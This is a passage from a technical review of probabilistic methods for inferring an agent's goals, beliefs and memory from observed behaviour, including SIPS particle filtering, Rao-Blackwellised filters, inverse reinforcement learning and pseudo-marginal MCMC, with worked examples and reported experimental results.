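Rejuvenation makes random changes to the particles after resampling. In SIPS, the observer randomly chooses whether to change each particle's goal or revise its plan. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' illustrative runs, the observer changed the goal with probability 0.25.

To change the goal, the observer favours goals that are close to the agent's present state s. It proposes goal g with probability

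Q(g) ∝ exp(−h(s, g))

where h is the same quick estimate of remaining cost that guides the agent's search. It then simulates a complete new history for that goal, from the agent's starting state to the present.

The observer accepts or rejects the new history with a version of the test used in Markov chain Monte Carlo. If all goals had the same prior probability, the acceptance ratio for a change from g to g′ is

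α = [Q(g)/Q(g′)] × [P(observations | new history)/P(observations | old history)]

The observer accepts the change with probability α, or always if α is at least 1. The first factor corrects for the observer proposing nearby goals more often. The second favours histories that fit the observations better.

In the six-particle example, suppose the yellow gem is now three squares away and the red one five. The observer proposes yellow e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as red. If it proposes changing a particle from yellow to red, and the new history also goes right, right and up, α is 7.4 and the observer accepts the change. With equally good histories, it accepts a change from red back to yellow only 14 per cent of the time. This lower acceptance rate offsets the more frequent proposals of yellow, so the agent's position alone doesn't make either goal more probable. Without the correction, particles would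 accumulate at whichever gem the agent was passing.

But the new history has to match everything the agent has done, so a goal is hard to restore late in a long run. If a simulated agent with the right goal had a 50 per cent chance of matching each of five stretches of planning, only one new history in 32 would match all five. If the new history puts the agent on a diagonally neighbouring square at even one step, the chance of acceptance falls to about one in 1.2 million.

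The second kind of change keeps the goal and repairs the plan. The observer finds where the simulated agent departed from the real one, randomly picks a time near that point, and replans from there. The red particle with the plan "right, up, up" first differed from the real agent at its second step. Replanning from that step could produce "right, right, up", which fits all three observations.

The acceptance test again compares how well the two histories fit. It also corrects for how likely the observer was to choose that time and new plan, compared with how likely it would be to make the reverse change. These corrections are hard to work out by hand, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Gen, a programming system for probabilistic models that calculates them automatically.

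According to Kantas and colleagues, changes of this kind restore variety without altering the distribution that the filter is meant to estimate. Letting the fixed quantity drift a little at each step is simpler, but it introduces a bias that is hard to measure. Even with accepted changes, errors still build up over time, and separate runs on the same data can give quite different answers.

Rejuvenation also takes computation. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses a particle filter to infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, and its rejuvenation step replaces one rule at a time. With 10 particles, the filter sometimes found good rules too late for the player to survive. It was more reliable with 20, but a language model had to evaluate all the particles at every rejuvenation step, and this was the slowest part of the method. A 2024 extension of SIPS by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues uses a variant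 of rejuvenation to add goals that were not on the original list.

### Accuracy and speed in four domains

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains. Taxi, in which a driver takes a passenger across a grid to one of three destinations, has 125 states. Doors, Keys and Gems has three possible goals, and Block Words, the puzzle with lettered blocks, has five. Both have about 100,000 states. Intrusion Detection, in which an attacker carries out one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to 10 servers, has about 10³⁰ states.

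They compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both of which use the Boltzmann rule. Before watching the agent, both versions estimate the value of every state for every goal, repeatedly updating one state at a time. The standard baseline picks states at random and makes up to 250,000 updates. The informed baseline receives all the test trajectories in advance and updates only the states that appear in them, so it needs at most 10,000 updates. It could not follow a live agent, but it shows how well the Boltzmann rule performs when computation is not the limiting factor.

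The table shows how often each method gave the true goal the highest probability after a quarter, a half and three quarters of a trajectory. The times are averages per step and include the computation done before the first step.

| Domain | Method | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | SIPS | 53% | 56% | 67% | 2.55 |
| | Standard baseline | 33% | 42% | 92% | 0.16 |
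| | Informed baseline | 42% | 44% | 86% | 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | SIPS | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.86 |
| | Standard baseline | 33% | 33% | 33% | 154 |
| | Informed baseline | 44% | 60% | 80% | 7.01 |
| Block Words | SIPS | 78% | 84% | 91% | 4.15 |
| | Standard baseline | 42% | 49% | 56% | 63.6 |
| | Informed baseline | 73% | 80% | 96% | 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection | SIPS | 65% | 87% | 87% | 28.0 |
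| | Standard baseline | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1,069 |
| | Informed baseline | 94% | 100% | 100% | 6.00 |

SIPS inferred goals far more accurately than the standard baseline in the three large domains. In two of them, the baseline was no better than guessing because its updates covered too few of the states. The baseline also took far longer. In Intrusion Detection, it needed five hours before the first step, while SIPS needed about six minutes. These times are only roughly comparable because the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, but SIPS also visited only about one-nineteenth as many states in that domain.

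The result was reversed in Taxi, which has only 125 states, few enough for the baseline to solve the whole problem for every destination. The baseline was less accurate than SIPS early on but much more accurate after three quarters of the trajectory, and it took a sixteenth of the time. A particle filter has little advantage when the observer has enough computation to solve the problem exactly.

The informed baseline was ahead of SIPS by the three-quarter mark in all four domains, and from the start in Intrusion Detection. The standard baseline therefore did poorly in large domains mostly because they were hard to solve, not because it used the Boltzmann rule. With enough computation, an observer using that rule could often do better than SIPS on these trajectories.

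SIPS was more confident than either baseline in the large domains. In Block Words, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.90 after three quarters of a trajectory, compared with 0.45 for the informed baseline. Because SIPS assumes that the agent follows its plan exactly, a few steps can be strong evidence for a particular plan and goal.

That confidence was sometimes misplaced. On the imperfect trajectories in Intrusion Detection, the average probability of the true goal was 0.80 at the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that large is possible only if the probability was close to 1 in about four out of five runs and close to 0 in the rest. Both figures were the same at the three-quarter mark, as one would expect if some runs had lost the true goal and could not recover it.

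Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left rejuvenation out of these tests because it was hard to tune and slowed the method down, and because SIPS performed well without it when its settings matched the agent's. They needed it for the run that ended at a locked door, and for highly imperfect plans more generally. The accuracy figures therefore come from a simpler algorithm than the one they describe, and the published speeds exclude the time needed to recover lost goals.

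SIPS also did worse in a third comparison, against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which finds a new optimal plan for every goal after every step. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, that method always identified the true goal, except on imperfect trajectories in Doors, Keys and Gems, where it was right 83 per cent of the time. SIPS was right between 67 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the domain and type of trajectory.

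The adapted method took up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. In Intrusion Detection, it needed over five minutes per step, compared with about half a minute for SIPS. Its probabilities could also be uninformative. Halfway through the Taxi trajectories, it always ranked the true destination first but gave it an average probability of about 0.36, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The method also cannot handle what happens after an irreversible failure, and three of the four domains do not test this.

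### Comparisons with people and with other planners

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether SIPS revises its estimates of an agent's goal when people do. They showed participants 10 trajectories in the gem puzzle, six of them imperfect or failed, and asked them every six steps to rate how likely each gem was to be the goal. SIPS's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average ratings, compared with 0.51 for the informed baseline. In the run where the agent goes back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.

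This was a pilot study with eight participants according to the paper and five according to its supplement, all from MIT. The researchers also chose trajectories that included notable mistakes, which favours a method designed to explain mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues later found similarly high correlations in experiments with the same filter and more participants.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended SIPS to infer mental states besides goals. This version returns to the Boltzmann rule for actions and uses fast incremental planning to estimate costs. It was tested on five versions of the gem puzzle, including one in which a key opens several doors and one with two players. Its correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, about as high as the correlations between two halves of the participants. A model can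 therefore match people's judgements in this puzzle without sampling partial plans, although the trajectories differed from those in the 2020 study.

In their robustness tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how accurate SIPS is when it misjudges how the agent plans, which is a separate question from whether it agrees with people. They kept SIPS's assumptions the same and changed the agents. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark.

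| Agent | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| As SIPS assumes, with an average budget of 38 states | 73% | 87% |
| Average budget of 18 states | 60% | 83% |
| Average budget of 8 states | 53% | 70% |
| More random search (γ = 0.5) | 67% | 83% |
| Follows the Boltzmann rule | 58% | 82% |
| Always plans optimally | 80% | 80% |
| Human players | 79% | 73% |

The human results come from five people, who each played 15 games in each domain with an assigned goal. Guessing the goal at random would be right 33 per cent of the time in the first domain and 20 per cent in the second. SIPS inferred these players' goals well even though nobody knows how they planned.

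Lower accuracy for agents with smaller budgets could be due to the observer's wrong assumptions or to behaviour that is harder to interpret. To separate the two, the supplement also includes results for observers with the correct assumptions. For gem-seeking agents with an average budget of 8 states, accuracy was 73 per cent when the observer assumed the correct budget and 53 per cent when it assumed 38. But for agents with a budget of 18, accuracy was higher when the observer wrongly assumed 8 (77 per cent) than when it assumed the correct budget (63 per cent). Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

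The heuristic made a larger difference in Block Words. Some agents used a fairly good estimate of how many moves remained, while others only counted the missing parts of the goal. When agents used the good heuristic, the observer's accuracy was 77 per cent if it assumed the same one, but 33 per cent if it assumed that they counted missing parts. When agents counted missing parts, accuracy was around 40 per cent whatever the observer assumed, because their behaviour was so erratic. Underestimating an agent's heuristic can therefore reduce accuracy more than misjudging its budget.

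All the domains were deterministic, meaning each action had only one possible result. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers named this as a main concern. The agent model can replan when something unexpected happens, but the experiments do not show how many particles SIPS would need if chance also affected the agent's path.

### Sampling the goal and calculating the rest exactly

A particle in SIPS has to be right about both the goal and the plan. An observer can get by with fewer particles if it samples only part of each hypothesis and calculates the probabilities of the rest exactly. This is called Rao-Blackwellised filtering, after a theorem in statistics. If x stands for everything the observer does not know apart from the goal g, the joint posterior splits into two factors:

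P(g, x | observations) = P(g | observations) × P(x | g, observations)

The observer samples g and calculates the second factor exactly with a formula. Each particle then contains one goal and a probability distribution over x instead of a single guess. Doucet and colleagues prove that the variance of the weights is never larger than if the observer had sampled both g and x. The improvement is greatest when x remains very uncertain after the goal is known. Each particle takes more computation, however, so the method is worthwhile only if the exact calculation is quick.

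In one example, a robot explores a 10 by 10 grid of black and white squares. Its motors and colour sensor are unreliable, so it must work out both where it is and what the map looks like. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps. But if the robot knew its exact path, it would know which square each reading came from, and it could calculate the probability that each square is black separately. Sampling paths, and storing a probability for every square with each path, gave good results with only 100 particles.

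The same approach works for some agents with plans inside plans, such as someone who walks to a door so they can leave a room and go home. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2011) samples part of such a hierarchy and calculates the rest. The computation grows in proportion to the number of levels, which does not affect the sampling error.

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, apply the idea to an agent moving across open ground. Each particle contains a possible goal, described by the centre and radius of a circular area and the time by which the agent intends to reach it. The observer estimates the agent's path with a Kalman filter instead of sampling it. The filter combines a predicted position with a noisy measurement, and is exact when the motion is linear and the noise is normally distributed.

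This requires a strong assumption about how the agent moves:

velocity = −λ × (position − centre of the goal) + disturbance

The agent heads straight for the centre of its goal at a speed of λ times its distance from the centre, apart from a disturbance of at most d. λ is the larger of 2d/r and ln(2R/r)/t, where r is the radius of the goal, R is the radius of the whole area and t is the arrival time. This guarantees that the agent arrives on time and stays in the goal. If d = 0.2, r = 1, R = 20 and t = 20, the two terms are 0.40 and 0.18, so λ = 0.40. Ignoring the disturbance, an agent 10 metres from the centre then moves towards it at 4 metres per second, and slows to 2 metres per second by the time it is 5 metres away.

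For each particle, the observer predicts the agent's next position, corrects the prediction with the new measurement and updates the particle's weight. The standard method bases the weight on how well the particle predicted the measurement before the correction, but Wang and colleagues' formula uses the corrected position, which already includes the measurement. As a result, their weights change less with each observation than they would under exact calculation.

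Resampling also differs from SIPS. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, the observer keeps the particles with the highest weights, copies them in proportion to their weights and fills the few remaining places with new random goals. A discarded goal can return this way, but because there is no acceptance test, a new goal gets the same weight as the others even if it fits the agent's earlier movements badly. Only later observations can correct this.

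In 100 simulated runs with 1,200 particles, the observer took an average of 3.3 seconds to locate the goal, which the agents had at least 20 seconds to reach. By the end, the average error was about 0.23 metres for the centre of the goal, 0.26 metres for its radius and 0.73 seconds for the arrival time. Discarding particles with negligible weight barely changed these errors.

The last two errors are harder to interpret than the first because the predicted path depends on the radius and the arrival time only through λ. In the example above, arrival times of 20 and 30 seconds would give the same λ and therefore the same path. The observer cannot distinguish such combinations by watching, so the small errors probably depend partly on the range of values the simulation allowed.

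Wang and colleagues also did not run an ordinary particle filter for comparison, so the experiment does not measure how much computation the exact calculation saved. Every simulated agent moved as the observer assumed. The method would suit a drone or a boat in open space better than an agent in a maze. Someone who first walks away from a gem to fetch a key breaks the assumption, and the observer would conclude that the goal was near the key.

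## Inferring the world model together with the goal

SIPS samples an agent's goal and plans, but its simulated agents always know where everything is and what each action does. A real agent can be wrong about either. Someone may walk to a shop that has closed, or steer a boat as if it turned faster than it does. Looking around usually corrects a mistake about where things are, so the observer has to track a changing belief. A mistake about what actions do can persist despite a lot of practice, so the observer can treat it as fixed and learn it over many tasks.

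### Following a belief that changes

In their 2017 study of food trucks, Baker and colleagues represent the agent's belief as a probability for each possible state of the world. For a single action a, their observer computes

P(g, b₀, b₁, v, s | a) ∝ P(g, b₀, s) × P(v | s) × P(b₁ | b₀, v) × P(a | b₁, g)

Here s is the actual situation, b₀ is the agent's initial belief, v is what it sees, b₁ is its belief after looking, and g is its goal, which in this study is a utility for each truck. P(g, b₀, s) is the prior. P(v | s) models what the agent sees, assumed to be exactly what is in its line of sight. P(b₁ | b₀, v) models the agent's belief update by Bayes' rule, and P(a | b₁, g) is the Boltzmann rule applied to expected utility. For a longer path, the observer repeats the last three factors at every step, keeping the goal fixed and carrying the belief forward.

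The student chooses first to pass the Korean truck, and then to turn back once he has seen the Lebanese one. For simplicity, the example assumes that he starts out certain of what is in the far parking spot and that he takes the better option with probability 0.9 at each choice. The observer considers six rankings of the three trucks and three initial beliefs (Lebanese truck, Mexican truck or empty spot), and gives all 18 combinations the same prior probability.

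Walking past the Korean truck is the better option only if the student expects to find a truck he likes more. Once he sees what is there, turning back is the better option only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, whatever he expected before. If he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expected the Mexican one, he chose the better option both times, and the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No other combination of ranking and expectation has a likelihood above 0.09.

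| | After he walks past the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican most | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Likes Lebanese most | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Likes Korean most | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Had expected the Mexican truck | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Had expected the Lebanese truck | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Had expected an empty spot | 0.09 | 0.15 |

When the student turns back, the observer raises the probability that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. This is an estimate of the student's earlier belief, since by then he knows the truck isn't there.

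Baker and colleagues' program weighs every combination in this way, which they note could become intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that people might instead alternate between inferring preferences and beliefs, first using the whole path to infer what the student likes while assuming nothing about his beliefs, then using the answer to infer what he believed. This takes less computation but can make the observer overconfident. In the example, the most probable ranking is Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. Treating that ranking as certain would raise the probability that the student expected the Mexican truck from 0.58, its value in the joint posterior, to 0.82.

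### Food trucks and hidden carts

The first of the study's two experiments varied the trucks present, the building layout, the student's starting point and his path. This produced 78 short animations, and Baker and colleagues analysed the 73 in which a rational agent could have taken the student's path. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot.

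In the second experiment, viewers saw only the agent's path, not the food. Three carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in three places, one in each. The agent preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and either or both of the Afghani and Burmese carts could be closed. There are six ways to place the carts and four combinations of open and closed, making 24 possible worlds. The analysis included 176 people, who rated how probable each of the six arrangements was.

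A viewer can sometimes identify the carts from the agent's path. In one example, the agent looks at the north spot, goes on to look at the west spot, then returns to eat at the north one. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to the east spot to look for Afghani food, so the west cart must have been Afghani and closed. His next choice was Burmese, so the north cart was Burmese. Both the participants and the model strongly favoured this arrangement.

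The table shows how well four models' predictions correlated with people's average ratings.

| Model | What the agent likes | What it had believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving beliefs out of the model also made its estimates of the agent's preferences worse, as expected if the two depend on each other. The motion-cue model, which uses only what the agent moves towards, matched people's belief ratings about as well as joint inference did. But it had ten weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment and needed 48 new ones for the second, while joint inference used the same principles in both.

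The 73 animations test the model's predictions about preferences less well than their number suggests. They fall into seven types, such as those in which the student goes straight to the near truck or checks the far spot and comes back, and people's ratings of what the student liked hardly varied within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was only 0.07 for preferences, compared with 0.28 for beliefs.

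The model needs a plan for every initial belief it considers, and each plan must specify an action for everything the agent might see. If there were six carts in six places, and any cart except the least preferred could be closed, there would be 23,040 possible worlds instead of 24. Baker and colleagues used approximate planners even for their small problems, and they note that these planners can handle millions of states in some cases.

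An observer can also use the joint posterior to decide whether to keep watching. In Ying and colleagues' treasure hunt, a player could watch the other player or move at each step, and watching used fewer points than moving. Their model simulates what the other player would do under each possible goal and belief, and watches only if the information would save more points than watching uses. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.83 with the behaviour of 206 participants. On one map, adding two wizards who might hold the amulet raised the average time people watched from 2.9 steps to 7. People used an average of 77.4 points per game, close to the model's 76.7. A version of the model that assumed both players wanted the same treasure used 83.7.

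### Learning what the agent thinks its actions do

A mistaken belief about the effects of actions is harder to detect. If someone fires a spacecraft's engine and crashes, the observer sees what the engine does but not what the pilot expected it to do. The only evidence of what the pilot expected is the pilot's choices, which also depend on the goal.

The simplest solution is to watch the agent pursue a goal that the observer already knows. Suppose a player presses "left", and the observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the player has mixed up the left and right buttons. If players press the button they believe is right with probability 0.9, the probability that this player wants to go right is 0.26. The observer then asks the player to go right, and the player presses "left" three times. This raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.2 to 0.99. If the player then presses "left" when the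 goal is unknown, the probability that they want to go right is 0.90.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, extend this approach to problems with continuous movement. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the beliefs about actions that make a person's choices on known tasks most probable. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the person thinks action a leads from state s to state s′. The value of an action is then

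Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

R is the known reward for the task, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is a smoothed version of the value of the best action in s, which is why the method is called "soft". The person chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the Boltzmann rule with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards.

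Solving these equations from scratch for every candidate T would take a lot of computation. Reddy and colleagues instead adjust T and Q together to minimise

−Σ ln P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is small when the observed actions are probable. δ(s, a) is the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q, and ρ sets the weight of these gaps. The observer cannot check every state in a continuous space, so the method uses a random sample.

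With only one known task, the method can infer that the person holds the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the target, because that belief explains any behaviour. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs must explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that any effect the person expects from an action is the real effect of some available action, as when someone mixes up two buttons. In simulations, the inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the extra assumption helped when the simulated person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

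They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as known tasks, and the method could vary seven settings of the game's physics, including engine power and speed. It inferred that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits how they crashed, since they seemed to underestimate gravity.

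Reddy and colleagues used the inferred beliefs to help the players. For each button press, a program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would really take it there, without knowing which landing site the player was aiming for. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. These results are encouraging but indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the pilot believes about how it moves.

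### Learning the rewards at the same time

Known tasks are not always available. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the problem with three unknowns: the agent's rewards, what it believes its actions do, and what they really do. The probability of the observed behaviour is a product over all the steps:

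Π_t P(a_t | s_t, rewards, believed effects) × P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t, real effects)

The agent's choices are evidence about its rewards and beliefs, and the outcomes are evidence about the real effects of its actions. Herman and colleagues adjust the estimated rewards, beliefs and effects together to maximize the joint probability of the observed choices and outcomes.

In their experiments, however, they assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct. Its choices were therefore also evidence about the real effects of its actions, including actions that nobody saw it take. Their simulated agent crossed a map made from a satellite image, where a step in the intended direction succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent in forest. An agent that takes the long way round a forest is probably avoiding bad footing, so an observer can learn something about the forest without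 seeing the agent enter it. With few recorded journeys, using the agent's choices as evidence gave more accurate estimates of the effects than using outcomes alone. If the agent were wrong about the forest, though, the observer would make the same mistake.

A compromise is to assume that the agent's beliefs are roughly right. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a prior in which a parameter λ sets how accurate the agent's beliefs are assumed to be:

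P(rewards, beliefs) ∝ exp(λ × Σ_t ln T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t))

T is again what the agent believes its actions do. The sum is high if the agent would have expected the outcomes that followed its actions. This prior is unusual because it depends on the observed outcomes.

Suppose an agent pushes a stiff door ten times, and it opens eight times. The observer considers whether the agent thinks each push works with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Under the prior, the accurate belief, 0.8, is 4,096^λ times as probable as the other.

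| λ | Prior odds in favour of the accurate belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 4,096 to 1 |

At λ = 0 the observer relies entirely on the agent's choices. At λ = 1 the observer prefers to explain those choices by the inaccurate belief only if that belief makes them thousands of times more probable.

Without such a prior, high rewards and optimistic beliefs can explain the same choice. An agent that walks into a forest may like forests or may think this one is easy to walk through. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces this ambiguity only "to some extent", and in some cases goals and beliefs are provably impossible to separate, even in principle. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of Herman and colleagues' method on a simulated agent with mistaken beliefs. The variant did better than chance but much worse than first learning the agent's beliefs on known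 tasks.

Wei and colleagues' method also returns a single best estimate of the rewards and beliefs. It finds the combination that maximises the average of

ln P(a_t | s_t) + λ ln T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

They note that approximate methods could produce the full posterior, but they did not compute it. A single estimate leaves out rival explanations, such as the possibility in the coffee and tea example that the agent wants tea and holds the opposite belief.

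The aim was to learn how to perform a task from a limited set of recordings, and a single estimate may be enough for that. When λ is large, the estimated beliefs are accurate wherever the agent went and pessimistic about places it avoided, so a robot that plans with them stays close to what the recordings cover. This version of the method did better than earlier ones at controlling simulated robots. But good control does not show that the inferred beliefs are the agent's own, since the agent may have avoided a place for reasons other than expecting trouble there.

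Some agents are both unsure of the present state and wrong about how the world works. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) study such agents in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, using a task designed for animals. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and the animal has to steer to that spot, judging how far it has gone only from the apparent motion of the ground. A scientist can record the animal's movements but not what it perceived.

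The method first trains a neural network to act well under a wide range of possible beliefs and rewards. It then guesses the agent's parameters, draws 50 possible sequences of private perceptions and beliefs, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable. It repeats the sampling and adjustment until the estimate settles. The estimates closely matched the true parameters of simulated agents, but the paper does not apply the method to real animals. Although the method uses sampling, it returns only a single best estimate of the parameters.

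### An agent that forgets

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski use a nested particle filter to produce a sampled posterior over how forgetful an agent is and what it currently remembers. Their agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward for going to the arm marked with the same object. It sees only the squares around it, so it has to look in the room and remember the object.

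The parameter θ is the probability, at each step, that the agent loses any one memory of seeing the object. With θ = 0.4, a single memory has an 8 per cent chance of lasting five steps. If the agent has three memories, the chance that at least one lasts is 22 per cent. The agent accounts for its forgetting when it plans. At θ = 0 it looks once and goes to the correct arm. At 0.4 it stays to look several times, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1 looking is pointless, so it picks an arm at random.

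The filter can treat going back to check as a sensible action by an agent that has forgotten. Each outer particle contains a value of θ, and each has its own set of inner particles, which contain possible versions of what an agent with that θ remembers. After each action, the observer updates them as follows:

1. In every inner particle, add the agent's latest observation to its memory and randomly delete sightings at the rate θ.
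2. Work out what an agent with that memory would believe about the maze.
3. Look up the probability that an agent with that belief and that θ would take the observed action.
4. Multiply the inner particle's weight by this probability.
5. Multiply each outer particle's weight by the average of the probabilities from its inner particles, weighted by their weights before step 4.
6. Rescale the outer weights to add up to 1, and do the same for each set of inner weights.

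Suppose there are two equally weighted outer particles, each with three equally weighted inner particles. The agent saw a ball in the room and has just turned into the arm marked with a ball.

| Outer particle | Inner likelihoods | Average | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| θ = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

At θ = 0.7, two of the simulated agents still remember the ball and would very probably turn that way. The third has forgotten it and would probably go back to check. At θ = 1, all three have forgotten and choose at random. The new outer weights are 0.63/(0.63 + 0.50) ≈ 0.56 for θ = 0.7 and 0.44 for θ = 1. The inner weights at θ = 0.7 also change, from 1/3 each to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. So the observer has learned a little about how forgetful the agent is and rather more about what it would remember if θ were 0.7.

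The belief in step 2 takes more work than usual. An ordinary Bayesian agent can update its last belief with each new observation, but losing a memory changes what the agent makes of everything that came before. The observer has to replay the remembered history from the start. For a maze with |S| states, this takes computation of order t × |S| at step t, so one update of the whole filter takes

(number of outer particles) × (number of inner particles) × t × |S|

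Exact inference sums over all possible memories, so it takes on the order of |S|^t × t! operations. With 20 states and ten steps, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The filter needs about 220,000 with 11 outer particles and 100 inner particles per outer particle.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated agents with 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each test with five random seeds. After 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze, the estimate of θ was off by an average of 0.0087. The average error would be about this large if the filter settled on a neighbouring value in one run out of eleven and on the right value in the rest. The error had fallen by 90 per cent by step 45 and by 95 per cent by step 78. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter did not clearly distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, since agents with either value often act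 alike.

They also trained a simulated assistant that used these inferences. It learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful which way to go.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents forgot exactly as the observer assumed, and both agent and observer knew how the maze worked. The observer also knew what the agent had seen at each step and what its goal was, so the experiment tests inference about memory and beliefs but not about goals. The figures for computation at run time exclude the work of computing the policies used in step 3, which Zhu and colleagues did beforehand by training an agent for each value of θ. With ten possible goals, the observer would need 110 policies instead of 11, and every further unknown would multiply that number.

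### When a sampled likelihood is harmless

The average of 0.63 in the table is only an estimate, because three other random memories would have given a different number. Using a noisy estimate in place of a likelihood need not distort the posterior if the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

Andrieu and Roberts (2009) show in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* that an observer using Markov chain Monte Carlo can work with unbiased estimates of the likelihood and still sample from the exact posterior in the long run, provided it keeps the same estimate for as long as it stays at a hypothesis. If it makes a new estimate for the current hypothesis at every step, it samples from a different distribution.

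Suppose goals A and B have equal prior probabilities, and the observed actions have a likelihood of 0.5 under both. The observer knows the likelihood for A but has to estimate the likelihood for B by simulation, and each simulation returns 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. At every step, the observer considers switching to the other goal.

| What the observer does with the estimate for B | Long-run share of steps at A |
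|---|---|
| Keeps it until it leaves B | 0.50 |
| Makes a new one at every step | 0.56 |

When the observer keeps its estimates, it often rejects B because of an estimate of 0.1, but it also stays at B for longer after an estimate of 0.9, and the two effects cancel exactly. They don't cancel when it makes new estimates at every step. Running the chain for longer doesn't remove the resulting error, which shrinks only if each estimate uses more simulations.

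Because the observer keeps the estimates, it will be about ten times slower to leave a hypothesis if one lucky simulation overestimates that hypothesis's likelihood tenfold. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) notes that less variable estimates necessarily require more samples. The noise therefore affects how long the observer has to run the chain, but not the answer the chain approaches.

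A particle filter can supply the unbiased estimates, a combination that *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) calls particle Markov chain Monte Carlo. Zhu and colleagues decided against it because the chain would keep proposing new values of θ, each needing its own policy. The same principle applies to their nested filter, however. The product of one outer particle's averages over all the steps is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the agent's whole sequence of actions given that particle's θ. Rescaling the weights introduces a small bias, but it disappears as the number of outer particles grows, even if each has only a few inner particles.

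### When sampling biases the answer

The principle fails if the observer applies a nonlinear function to an estimate before averaging. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove that the result is then generally biased, and that the bias disappears only if the number of inner samples also grows. They mention simulations of agents that reason about other agents as a common case.

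Suppose an agent believes there is a 1/2 probability that a door on the left is open. Going left saves six steps if the door is open and wastes two if it is locked, so it saves two steps on average. With β = 1.1, the Boltzmann rule gives going left a probability of 0.90. Because the rule is nonlinear, an observer who estimates the average saving from randomly sampled worlds and then applies the rule gets a lower answer on average.

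| Sampled worlds per estimate | Average probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| Exact calculation | 0.90 |

The errors don't cancel because the rule flattens near 1. Overestimating the saving can raise the probability by at most 0.10, while underestimating it can lower the probability much further. Averaging a million one-world estimates would still give 0.55. The observer would then treat a step to the left as much weaker evidence about the agent's goal than it is.

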